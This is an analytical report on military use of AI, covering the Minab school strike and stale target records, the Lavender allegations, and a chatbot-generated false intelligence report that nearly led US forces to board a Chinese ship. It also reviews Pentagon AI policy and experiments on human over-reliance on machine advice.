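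Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the staff who might have asked about civilians. The Pentagon had built up civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Hegseth cut several of these teams by about 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Centcom later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. At half an hour per target, one person would need 500 hours to review 1,000 targets, while ten people would need 50 hours each.

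No member of the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of a staff shortage and partly because planners had decided not to involve the team. More staff alone would therefore not have been enough. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the school, but it would have included a map of the civilian surroundings, on which reviewers might have noticed a playground.

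Reports about an Israeli system called Lavender describe a similar problem with hurried review. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, cited six Israeli intelligence officers who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90% of the time. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

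The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders have not seen the system or the sample, so they cannot verify the error rate that anonymous officers claimed.

Twenty seconds may be enough to tell a man from a woman, but not to find out whether a man belongs to Hamas. In Minab, by contrast, a few minutes with a recent photograph might well have been enough, because markings painted on the ground were evidence that the site was a school.

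### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

Bloomberg's June article in the Los Angeles Times suggests automatically checking each target against public sources such as Google Maps. If the check flagged four of the five now-civilian sites on the earlier list of 1,000, along with 50 sites that are still military, only four of the 54 flags would be right. But seven analysts could review them all in a working day at an hour per flag, which would make the check much more useful than 500 alerts about old data.

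Whether the check would have caught this school depends on what the maps showed for Minab. Reuters found archived pages of the school's website that placed it next to the IRGC compound, so a broader search of public sources would probably have found it. But an adversary that knew about the check could label its barracks as clinics, so a match should prompt a human review rather than automatically remove the site from the list.

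Since the strike, Palantir has added a similar feature to Maven. According to one person familiar with the work, it re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for reasons to disqualify it, and has already caught some anomalies. This evidence is thin because the person gave no figures for correct or false alarms. The feature also needs information from outside the target record. If every field in the record describes a naval facility, the record contains no inconsistency to find, and the 2019 remark was in another tool. Staff who expected Maven to catch old data before it had this feature may now check even less.

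A stricter rule would make old records expire. A site could not go on a strike list unless a named analyst had checked its record against recent evidence in the past two years, say. This would have kept the school off the list if nobody had renewed its record. But several people reviewed the building after 2019 without changing anything, and any of them might have renewed the entry with the old label. The rule would also need to require the analyst to state what the building is used for now and which image shows it.

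Letting old target records expire would also have deprived commanders of many targets. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence began updating several thousand old target records there, and the work took more than a year. With Iran, under a hard rule, commanders would have had to delay the war, strike fewer fixed sites on the first day or demand an exception. The alerts that CNN describes were already a weak form of expiry with an exception, which senior officers used.

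A hard rule is easiest to justify for fixed, low-priority sites. Analysts put these last because they posed less danger to American forces, so waiting a few days to verify them would usually have done less harm. Commanders would object that people and equipment may leave a base after the first strikes, and that surprise was part of the plan for 28 February. That argument has some force for a headquarters full of officers, but much less for a building whose record nobody had properly checked in a decade. The rule must not apply to no-strike entries in the same database, because a hospital would then lose its protection if its record lapsed.

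The third remedy is to make target vetting compulsory. In vetting, officials test the accuracy of the intelligence behind each target, and Pentagon doctrine describes it as an "optional process". A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". According to the same article, Centcom did vet targets before the war, but that does not show that anyone vetted this record carefully. Compulsory vetting would help only if the officials had a recent image, enough time and access to remarks in the unconnected tools, because otherwise they would be checking the MIDB entry against itself.

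Connecting those tools to the target database is less dramatic than any of these rules, but it addresses what happened most directly. If the 2019 remark had appeared beside the target record, each later reviewer would have had a specific reason to doubt the label. Officers would find it much harder to approve a strike despite a note that the building has changed and may be a school than to override a general warning that the data are old, which doesn't identify what might be wrong.

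## The AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026

In spring 2026, during the war in which American missiles hit the Minab school, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report described its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from a chatbot. The officers who chose the Minab target had relied on an old human judgement that software stored and displayed, whereas software produced the false judgement about the ship.

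Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Many outlets repeated the story within days, but their reports do not corroborate it because they all rely on the same four people.

### From a cargo list to a boarding party

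US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, produced intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces, asked a chatbot about that intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (mainly intercepted communications) and produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

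Commanders treated the report as accurate. A Taiwanese retelling, UDN's *AI誤判中國船載核武計畫零件！美軍一度要攔截*, separates what each of CNN's sources said. All four said the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two, and one other person, said military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called the operation off. Most retellings credit only "officials". The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits more experienced analysts, as does the Arabic news site Arab48. Nobody has reported why they looked, so it is unclear whether the military always rechecks the evidence before a boarding, which would mean the safeguard worked, though late, or whether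 it was luck that somebody had doubts.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It also did not say where the ship was going, as the news agency AFP noted in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A version in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), says the ship was taking the parts to Iran. Iran is an obvious guess, but the other retellings do not support that detail.

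It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. If it searched secret holdings by itself, it was probably running on a classified government network. But The Indian Express reported that the analyst entered the secret material, which is possible with any chatbot, though doing so with a public one would be a serious security breach. The type of chatbot may matter less for accuracy. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff".

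The analyst may have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, but there is no evidence that they did. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth promoted the platform as a way to "conduct deep research" and "format documents", according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The analyst used AI for two similar tasks.

One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", but this is the least certain part of the story. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, a claim that is easier to defend. Whether anyone would have started shooting depends on things nobody has published, such as how the crew would have reacted and whether Chinese warships were nearby.

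### How a chatbot can get a cargo wrong

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece by calculating which words are likely to come next, given the question, any documents supplied and the patterns in its training text. The answers are often correct because true statements are often the likely ones. But this calculation doesn't check the finished sentence against the ship's actual cargo. A false sentence that fits the context well, known as a hallucination, can therefore appear in the same confident prose as a true one.

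Nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer, so the exact cause is unknown. But a model could misread a manifest at several points, because the entries are short and often vague. For example, an entry might list 40 vacuum pumps, which are used in both food-packaging plants and uranium enrichment plants. Such pumps often appear near the word "centrifuge" in writing about Iran. A model asked about a ship in the Gulf during a war over Iran's nuclear programme might therefore produce the nuclear explanation, even though food-packaging plants are far more common.

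A model can also link unrelated records. For example, the company shipping the pumps may have nearly the same name as one mentioned in an intercepted conversation about a weapons programme. A model may treat the two as one company without checking, which a careful analyst would do. The more secret and public material the model combines, the more such near matches it has to choose from.

Alternatively, the first answer may have been true. If the analyst asked whether any of the cargo could be useful in a nuclear weapons programme, it would have been correct to answer that the pumps could. AI would then have introduced the error when it shortened "could be useful in" to "components of". This is less likely, because CNN's account attributes the mistake to the chatbot's identification of the cargo. But rewriting can introduce new errors, and an analyst who checks only the first answer will not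 find them.

Developers can reduce these errors by making a model quote the passage behind each claim. This helps only if somebody reads the passage, because a genuine quotation about pumps does not show that the ship is carrying parts for a weapon. The Maritime Executive points out that newer models are less likely to invent things but still make mistakes.

A person quoted in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* said that similar hallucinations had occurred in the intelligence community since AI tools spread. That person gave no number, so outsiders cannot tell how common such errors are. In Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, CNN's sources also describe pressure to produce intelligence faster, and say that younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.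 These are impressions, and the one about younger analysts may reflect a common tendency of older officials to complain about younger ones.

### What the standard format hid

The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer, readers would have seen that it came from a chatbot, and some would have asked what the manifest listed. Instead, they received what Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.

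That habit was reasonable while a standard report took hours to write. Suppose analysts used to put nine in ten of their checked claims into such reports, but only one in ten of their unchecked ones, because a hunch rarely justified the work. Seeing a claim in a standard report then raised the odds that somebody had checked it by a factor of nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If AI can format a hunch in a minute, and analysts send out nine in ten of their unchecked claims too, that factor falls to one. The reports look the same as before, so a reader who has not noticed the change will overestimate the odds ninefold.

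The mixture of sources could have misled readers further, because a report that draws on both public information and intercepts seems independently corroborated. But if the chatbot connected the two, the whole claim depends on that connection, and it is possible that neither source mentioned nuclear parts.

Ordinary citations might not have exposed the problem either. An analyst could have honestly cited the intelligence from Hawaii, since it existed and concerned this ship. The missing information was that a chatbot had produced the nuclear claim from the manifest, which chatbot it was, and what the analyst had asked it. Keeping the question and answer with the report would have let any reader see this.

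Officials seem to have learned of AI's role only by investigating. The imagery agency NGA labels its machine-generated products, and a similar label here might have prompted the check hours earlier. But such labels lose their value once analysts use AI to tidy the prose of nearly every report. Marking the sentence in which software identified the cargo would be more useful.

### Where somebody could have caught the error

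| Stage | Check that could have caught the error |
|---|---|
| The chatbot answers | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest, line by line |
| AI writes the report | The analyst ties each claim to a passage and says which inferences came from software |
| The analyst sends it out | A second analyst opens the sources, and asks the command in Hawaii whether it agrees |
| Commanders plan a boarding | Planners look at the manifest and seek evidence of another kind, such as the shipper's records |
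| Aircraft take off | The commander first confirms that somebody has done all this |

The easiest check would have been for the analyst to compare the answer with the manifest, which might have taken minutes. But relying on the analyst for this check was risky, because the analyst had already accepted the answer and may have been in a hurry.

A check just before the use of force is easier to guarantee than a check of every report, because few reports lead to force. If a command receives 1,000 reports a week and rechecking the sources of each takes an hour, rechecking them all would occupy 25 analysts full-time. If it plans to use force based on two of them, rechecking those would take two hours. The reviewer would have to go back to the manifest, because rereading the finished report or putting the same documents into another chatbot could easily repeat the error.

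The commanders probably had time to check the report before they sent aircraft up. An officer who sees a missile warning has minutes, but a cargo ship making 14 knots covers only about 26 kilometres in an hour, and an aircraft can follow it. During a six-hour review, the ship would have travelled roughly 155 kilometres. That might have mattered if it was about to enter an Iranian port, but otherwise the commanders would have lost very little by waiting.

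The American government could also have asked Beijing or the shipping company to open the containers at the next port. An inspection could have shown whether the parts were on board. However, asking would have warned a guilty shipper, who might have thrown the parts overboard, so this option was better suited to weak evidence than to strong evidence. The evidence was in fact much weaker than the commanders believed.

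### The rules of 2026

The Pentagon had been encouraging its staff to use AI for months before the episode. Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 aims to make the armed forces "AI-first". *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes the strategy's plans to use AI in battle management, from campaign planning to the final steps of an attack, and to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. The memo announcing the strategy promised AI models to three million military and civilian personnel "at all classification levels".

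OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes an earlier experiment in which Marines on a long Pacific voyage used generative AI for the first time to sort foreign intelligence and alert their superiors to possible local threats.

The Pentagon has kept its older principles, which require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable and leave people responsible for judging its use. An analyst who took these seriously would probably have checked the cargo. But the traceability principle does not specifically require an analyst to save the chatbot's answer or a commander to ask for the manifest. Several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

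Directive 203 already required analysts to separate evidence from inference in written intelligence. It is unclear whether Special Operations Command held this report to that standard. If it did, the report broke an existing rule, and enforcing that rule would help more than adding a new one about chatbots.

In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum pushing the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that Trump told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies. These relationships could improve verification if the agencies learn from the companies where models fail, but they could equally just lead to more purchases.

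The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a review on 14 October of how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. The guidance is a 2021 memo with six tenets on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, out of more than 300 projects at the Pentagon. The ten projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main answers:

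- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in real operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are among 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the teams had at least begun to follow the tenets. A team that has identified risks may also be more careful than one that reports none. The three officials' lack of knowledge about monitoring is more worrying, because errors like the one about the ship appear only once people use a tool for real work.

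The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach the guidance, had permission in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, or one for every hundred projects, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and clarify the duties of the office in charge, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a binding departmental instruction.

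More trainers might not have prevented the analyst's mistake. The GAO looked at projects that officials were in charge of building, whereas the analyst was an ordinary user who typed a question into a chatbot. A project team can test a target detector on thousands of labelled images, but nobody can test a chatbot on every question that three million people might ask.

### The case for moving quickly

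Officials who want rapid adoption do not claim that AI is free of errors. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Both men are thinking partly of China, which they expect to use AI whether or not the United States does.

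Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read, and missing a weapons shipment is also a failure, even if the press never reports it. People also made grave errors without chatbots. Global Times quotes internet users who accuse the American military of blaming AI for its own poor analysis, and who recall the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons and the mistaken bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. They are partly right about the ship, since the analyst believed the chatbot and was then believed by commanders.

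But the argument for speed is about how soon agencies should have these tools, and it doesn't justify skipping a two-hour check before boarding a foreign ship. One of CNN's sources described the trade-off less favourably, saying that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Ratcliffe's promise to correct course also suits a faulty summary, which an agency can withdraw the next morning, better than a boarding in which people have died.

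In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director announced that the agency had used AI to write an intelligence report. The announcement does not establish that the report was accurate, but the CIA knew AI had written it and could examine it with that in mind. The commanders who received the report on the Chinese ship apparently had no warning that it was AI-assisted.

### Silence in Washington and doubts in Beijing

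Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* also mentions an unanswered request to the Pentagon. No official explanation seems to have followed. Arab48 writes that lawmakers called for a review of the rules on military AI, but it does not name the lawmakers, so this remains unconfirmed.

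The Chinese government does not appear to have commented officially either. The reaction in its press was fairly restrained. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the English edition of Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. It treats the episode as a real error, not as a pretext for seizing a Chinese ship.

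The story was probably more believable because it came from a leak that embarrassed the American military. If troops had boarded the ship and found ordinary cargo, and their government had then blamed a chatbot, the explanation would have looked like an excuse. Chinese specialists also had reason to find the story plausible. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, found that researchers linked to the Chinese military saw both benefits and risks in using generative AI for intelligence. Some Chinese researchers worry that commanders could trust automated assessments too much in a crisis, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Bulgarian site Actualno.

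Even if the next American accusation about a Chinese cargo is correct, Beijing can now answer that a chatbot probably made it up, and other governments will find that answer harder to dismiss than they would have before September 2026. To persuade them, the United States would have to show the manifest or get somebody to open the containers.

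## Experiments on how far people rely on machine advice

The analyst believed a chatbot's wrong answer about the Chinese ship, but people can also reject correct machine advice. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Overreliance contributed to two accidents in 2003, in which Patriot air-defence batteries killed three friendly airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to identification failures and partly to crews habitually leaving the system on its automatic settings.

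Over-reliance means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. Researchers count these mistakes in different ways, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose 100 people look at an enemy aircraft and 40 of them mistake it for a friendly one. A program then makes the same mistake, and 12 of the other 60 people change their answer to match. *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, counts every final answer that agrees with the wrong advice, which would put over-reliance at 52%. Counting only the people who changed their answer gives 12% of the whole group, or 20% of the 60 who were right at first, which is the best measure of the harm the advice did.

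### Aircraft identification by the public

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They practised on five pictures and learned each time whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which part of the aircraft was hidden.

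Participants gave a first answer. In most cases, they then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, using two quiz questions and questions about what the person had heard, read and used. People with mid-range scores were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice.

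| Measure of AI background | Switched, lowest scores | Switched, at the peak | Switched, highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. The pattern fits that explanation, but the result for the most knowledgeable people is based on a very small group, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The researchers also measured people's background instead of assigning it, so something else about the high scorers may explain their caution.

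Switching answers to follow the advice can be reasonable rather than a sign of over-reliance. Participants got an average of 53% of the practice pictures right, when guessing would have given them 50%. People that unsure have good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. The advice was wrong about half the time, but participants could not have known that. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how far people believe a description of an adviser than of how well they notice its mistakes.

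People who were better at the task relied less on the advice. Those who got every practice picture wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, and those who got all five right switched 18% of the time.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

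The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Both figures probably understate the problem, because the number of rounds counted is about what one would expect if rounds with correct advice were included. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. They estimated that the cadets switched in 8.3% of those rounds and the public in 18.2%, so the cadets were still less than half as likely to make the mistake.

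West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about decisions in war, which may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice pictures right against 52% for the comparison group. The public had also answered in 2022, before most people had experienced a chatbot's mistakes. The adjustment deals with some of this, but the academy also selects its students, and a survey cannot fully separate the effect of its courses from that of its admissions. Randomly assigning half of a class to take an AI course before the test would separate the two.

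The study's figures for under-reliance are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. But if the advice was correct in about half of all rounds, 44% of all rounds is nearly every round in which anyone could have rejected correct advice. The count therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot tell distrust of the program from confidence in one's first answer.

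The cadets paid more attention than the comparison group to how the adviser was described. They switched 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the comparison group switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, which it is as long as the description is true. In this experiment, though, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. An intelligence agency that labels its models "accredited" can expect trained officers to believe the label.

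Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect ordinary people to differ from military staff on this task. Their later work with Samotin gives such a reason. Samples of the public can still suggest the direction of an effect, for example that people rely on advice more when they are bad at a task, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained officer will make a mistake. Even the cadets, who were about 22 and had seconds to look at each picture, differ quite a bit from an analyst who has followed one country's missile forces for ten years.

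Neither aircraft study tested what people do when a machine fails to warn them. In rounds without advice, participants gave only one answer. Some staff who prepared targets before the Minab strike reportedly expected Maven to flag old data, but these experiments do not show how common such reliance is.

### German soldiers with an AI search tool

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, set a task closer to an analyst's work. They recruited 30 serving soldiers, aged 20 to 33, studying for a master's degree in intelligence at the German armed forces' university in Munich. The results exclude one of them for technical reasons. The soldiers had to brief a commander on the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, using 50 news articles in several languages about Syria and poison gas. Only about a third of the articles were directly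 useful.

Fourteen soldiers had a tool that answered questions from the articles, summarised them and highlighted names and places, while the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer factual questions and cite sources, then five minutes to judge how likely various statements were. Seven experienced military analysts did the same work without the AI or a time limit, taking 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. Their answers were used as the standard.

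| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the questions | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| Average distance from the experts' probability ratings, on a five-point scale | 0.85 | 1.04 |

The gain on the questions is large for such a small experiment, but it came mostly on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the town. On questions that needed an argument, the researchers could not show that the AI helped. The improvement in the probability ratings is only just statistically significant. The soldiers with the AI did better work but were about as confident in their judgements as the other group, which is some reassurance for anyone who fears that such tools mainly produce overconfidence.

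Two of the questions were traps. One asked which other countries had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and none had. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and a correct answer was that there were none. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. The group with the AI still scored higher than the group without it on every question except one, so it did better on at least one of the traps despite the tool's error. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers copied the false answers, which would have directly measured over-reliance.

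The traps resemble the mistake about the Chinese ship. A question such as "which of these items belong to a nuclear programme?" implies that some do, even when none do, and an analyst with 25 minutes may not check.

The experiment also does not show how much the AI would help an expert. The seven experienced analysts never used it, and they agreed with one another on some points that the students found hard. Nitzl and colleagues expect experienced analysts to value the tools even more, but this is a guess. No published experiment seems to measure how often serving intelligence analysts accept a wrong machine answer in their everyday work.

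### What officials and officers say about trust

Senior officials in Britain were more suspicious of AI than the people in the aircraft test. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study done for the British government at the Alan Turing Institute's security centre. The researchers interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, individually or in groups. They also ran an exercise about a threat to an election, in which 16 senior officials received invented results from a plausible AI classifier.

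The officials questioned the AI's results much more closely than they would normally question intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from other kinds of sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They thought an AI finding could justify an investigation but could not by itself justify drastic action.

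The officials' caution was sensible, but the exercise cannot show whether they were too cautious or not cautious enough. The scenario had no correct answer to compare their judgements with, and no second group received the same findings from a human source. Hughes and colleagues also warn that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. An official in a real crisis, with a minister waiting, might ask fewer questions.

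The officials in the exercise also knew that AI was involved, while the American commanders who sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship apparently did not. Readers can apply this kind of scrutiny only if someone tells them that AI was used. Yet most interviewees thought that a finished report usually needed to say only that AI had played a part, since the analyst was responsible for weighing its error rates. One worried that more detail about a tool might lead decision-makers to give it too much weight.

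American evidence on senior officers comes mainly from surveys. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine the Army using a new AI technology in a large war. He varied nine features of the technology, such as its purpose, precision and degree of human control, and the officers rated their trust in each combination (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

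| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared between people and AI | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it. These preferences are reasonable, but the officers never had to use the technology or catch it in an error, and users of a real system are not told exactly how precise it is. An officer who says that AI needs human oversight may still approve its suggestions with little checking.

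Lushenko (2023) argues in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can also endorse systems they do not trust. The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers, and on balance they rejected the idea that AI is more accurate than people. Their answers were consistent with their caution in the aircraft test. Yet in the statistical comparison, people's stated views of AI barely predicted who followed wrong advice, so a survey of trust is a weak substitute for a test with planted errors.

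### What makes people rely more or less

Experimental support is poor for having software explain itself, which governments often propose in response to worries about over-reliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared people who labelled items on their own with people who saw various kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, its help did the most damage if it gave a judgement together with evidence and reasoning, apparently because a good argument makes a wrong answer more persuasive. This kind of help cut the odds of a correct label by about half, so someone who would have been right 80% of the time unaided would be right only about 65% of the time.

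The same experiment gives weaker evidence about the effect of displaying a confidence level. People did significantly worse than unaided when they saw a wrong judgement with a confidence level, but not when they saw the judgement alone. The display may still have added very little harm, because the estimated drop in performance with it was barely greater than the largest estimated drop among the conditions that did not reach significance.

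Explanations may also have no measurable effect. In *From Text to Trust*, AI-written analysis did not significantly change over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy when people predicted others' incomes or chances of reoffending. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that concluded that the best designs make people engage with the output and check it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

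How people work with a chatbot gives some clue to whether they rely on it too much. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied people using a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. Those who accepted few of the errors read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently after checking the chatbot's response, while those who accepted many kept going back to it. An agency could look for such patterns in its software logs, but they do not prove that making a careless analyst read more slowly would make the analyst more careful.

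An older review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people missed more of a machine's errors when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports the worry that people stop checking a system that rarely fails, but a less accurate machine can still lead its users to make more mistakes. If a program is wrong once in 100 cases and its users accept 80% of its errors, they make 8 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If it is wrong once in 10 cases and they accept only 40%, they make 40.

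Many people recommend that analysts write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is plausible, because an analyst with a recorded answer has to notice any disagreement. Neither aircraft study tests the idea, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. An experimenter could easily add a group that sees the advice straight away.

The evidence on time pressure is similarly incomplete. Participants in the nine-country survey were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the shorter time may not have caused the increase. Horowitz and Kahn think earlier research in other fields has already established the effect of time limits well. Both groups in the German experiment had the same deadline, so it shows that AI can help people under time pressure but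 not whether time pressure makes them more gullible.

### Scoring forecasts

So far, this section has covered whether people trust a machine too much or too little. It is easier to tell whether the machine deserves their trust when it forecasts what will happen by a certain date, because people can later check the forecast against events. A record of 500 scored forecasts gives a government a much better reason to believe a program's next forecast than a persuasive explanation could.

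The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across many questions, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
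| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also encourages honesty, because forecasters can't expect to gain by sounding surer than they are. Few other rules for judging analysts have that property. Suppose a forecaster believes that a missile test has a 70% chance of happening within a month. Saying 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

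Language models have done fairly well by this measure. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a system that searched the news before answering questions from public forecasting sites. Its average Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the people on those sites. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, which uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored about 0.08 and the best language model about 0.10. Scores from the two tests are not comparable, because the questions differed in difficulty.

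The institute projected at the time that models would match superforecasters around late 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may already have closed. An official who dismisses machine forecasts because people forecast better is relying on evidence that is going out of date. But both averages mix questions about politics and conflict with others on subjects such as economics, and a model that predicts interest rates well may be worse at predicting artillery fire.

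Forecasts of rare events are harder to score. Suppose a government watches a neighbour for 1,000 months, and the neighbour attacks once. A forecaster who always gives a probability of zero scores 0.001, which looks almost perfect. A second forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of five months, including the month of the attack, and zero to the rest. That forecaster scores (0.64 + 4 × 0.04) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0008. The second forecaster is much more useful, because the government could put its forces on alert for those five months instead of being surprised, but the two scores differ by only 0.0002. With only one attack in the record, the difference could also be luck.

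An agency can partly address this problem by scoring forecasts of more common events that tend to come before an attack, such as large exercises or the recall of reservists. A program that cannot predict these events is unlikely to predict a war, but even one that can may miss a surprise attack, because the government planning it will try to make the preparations look routine.

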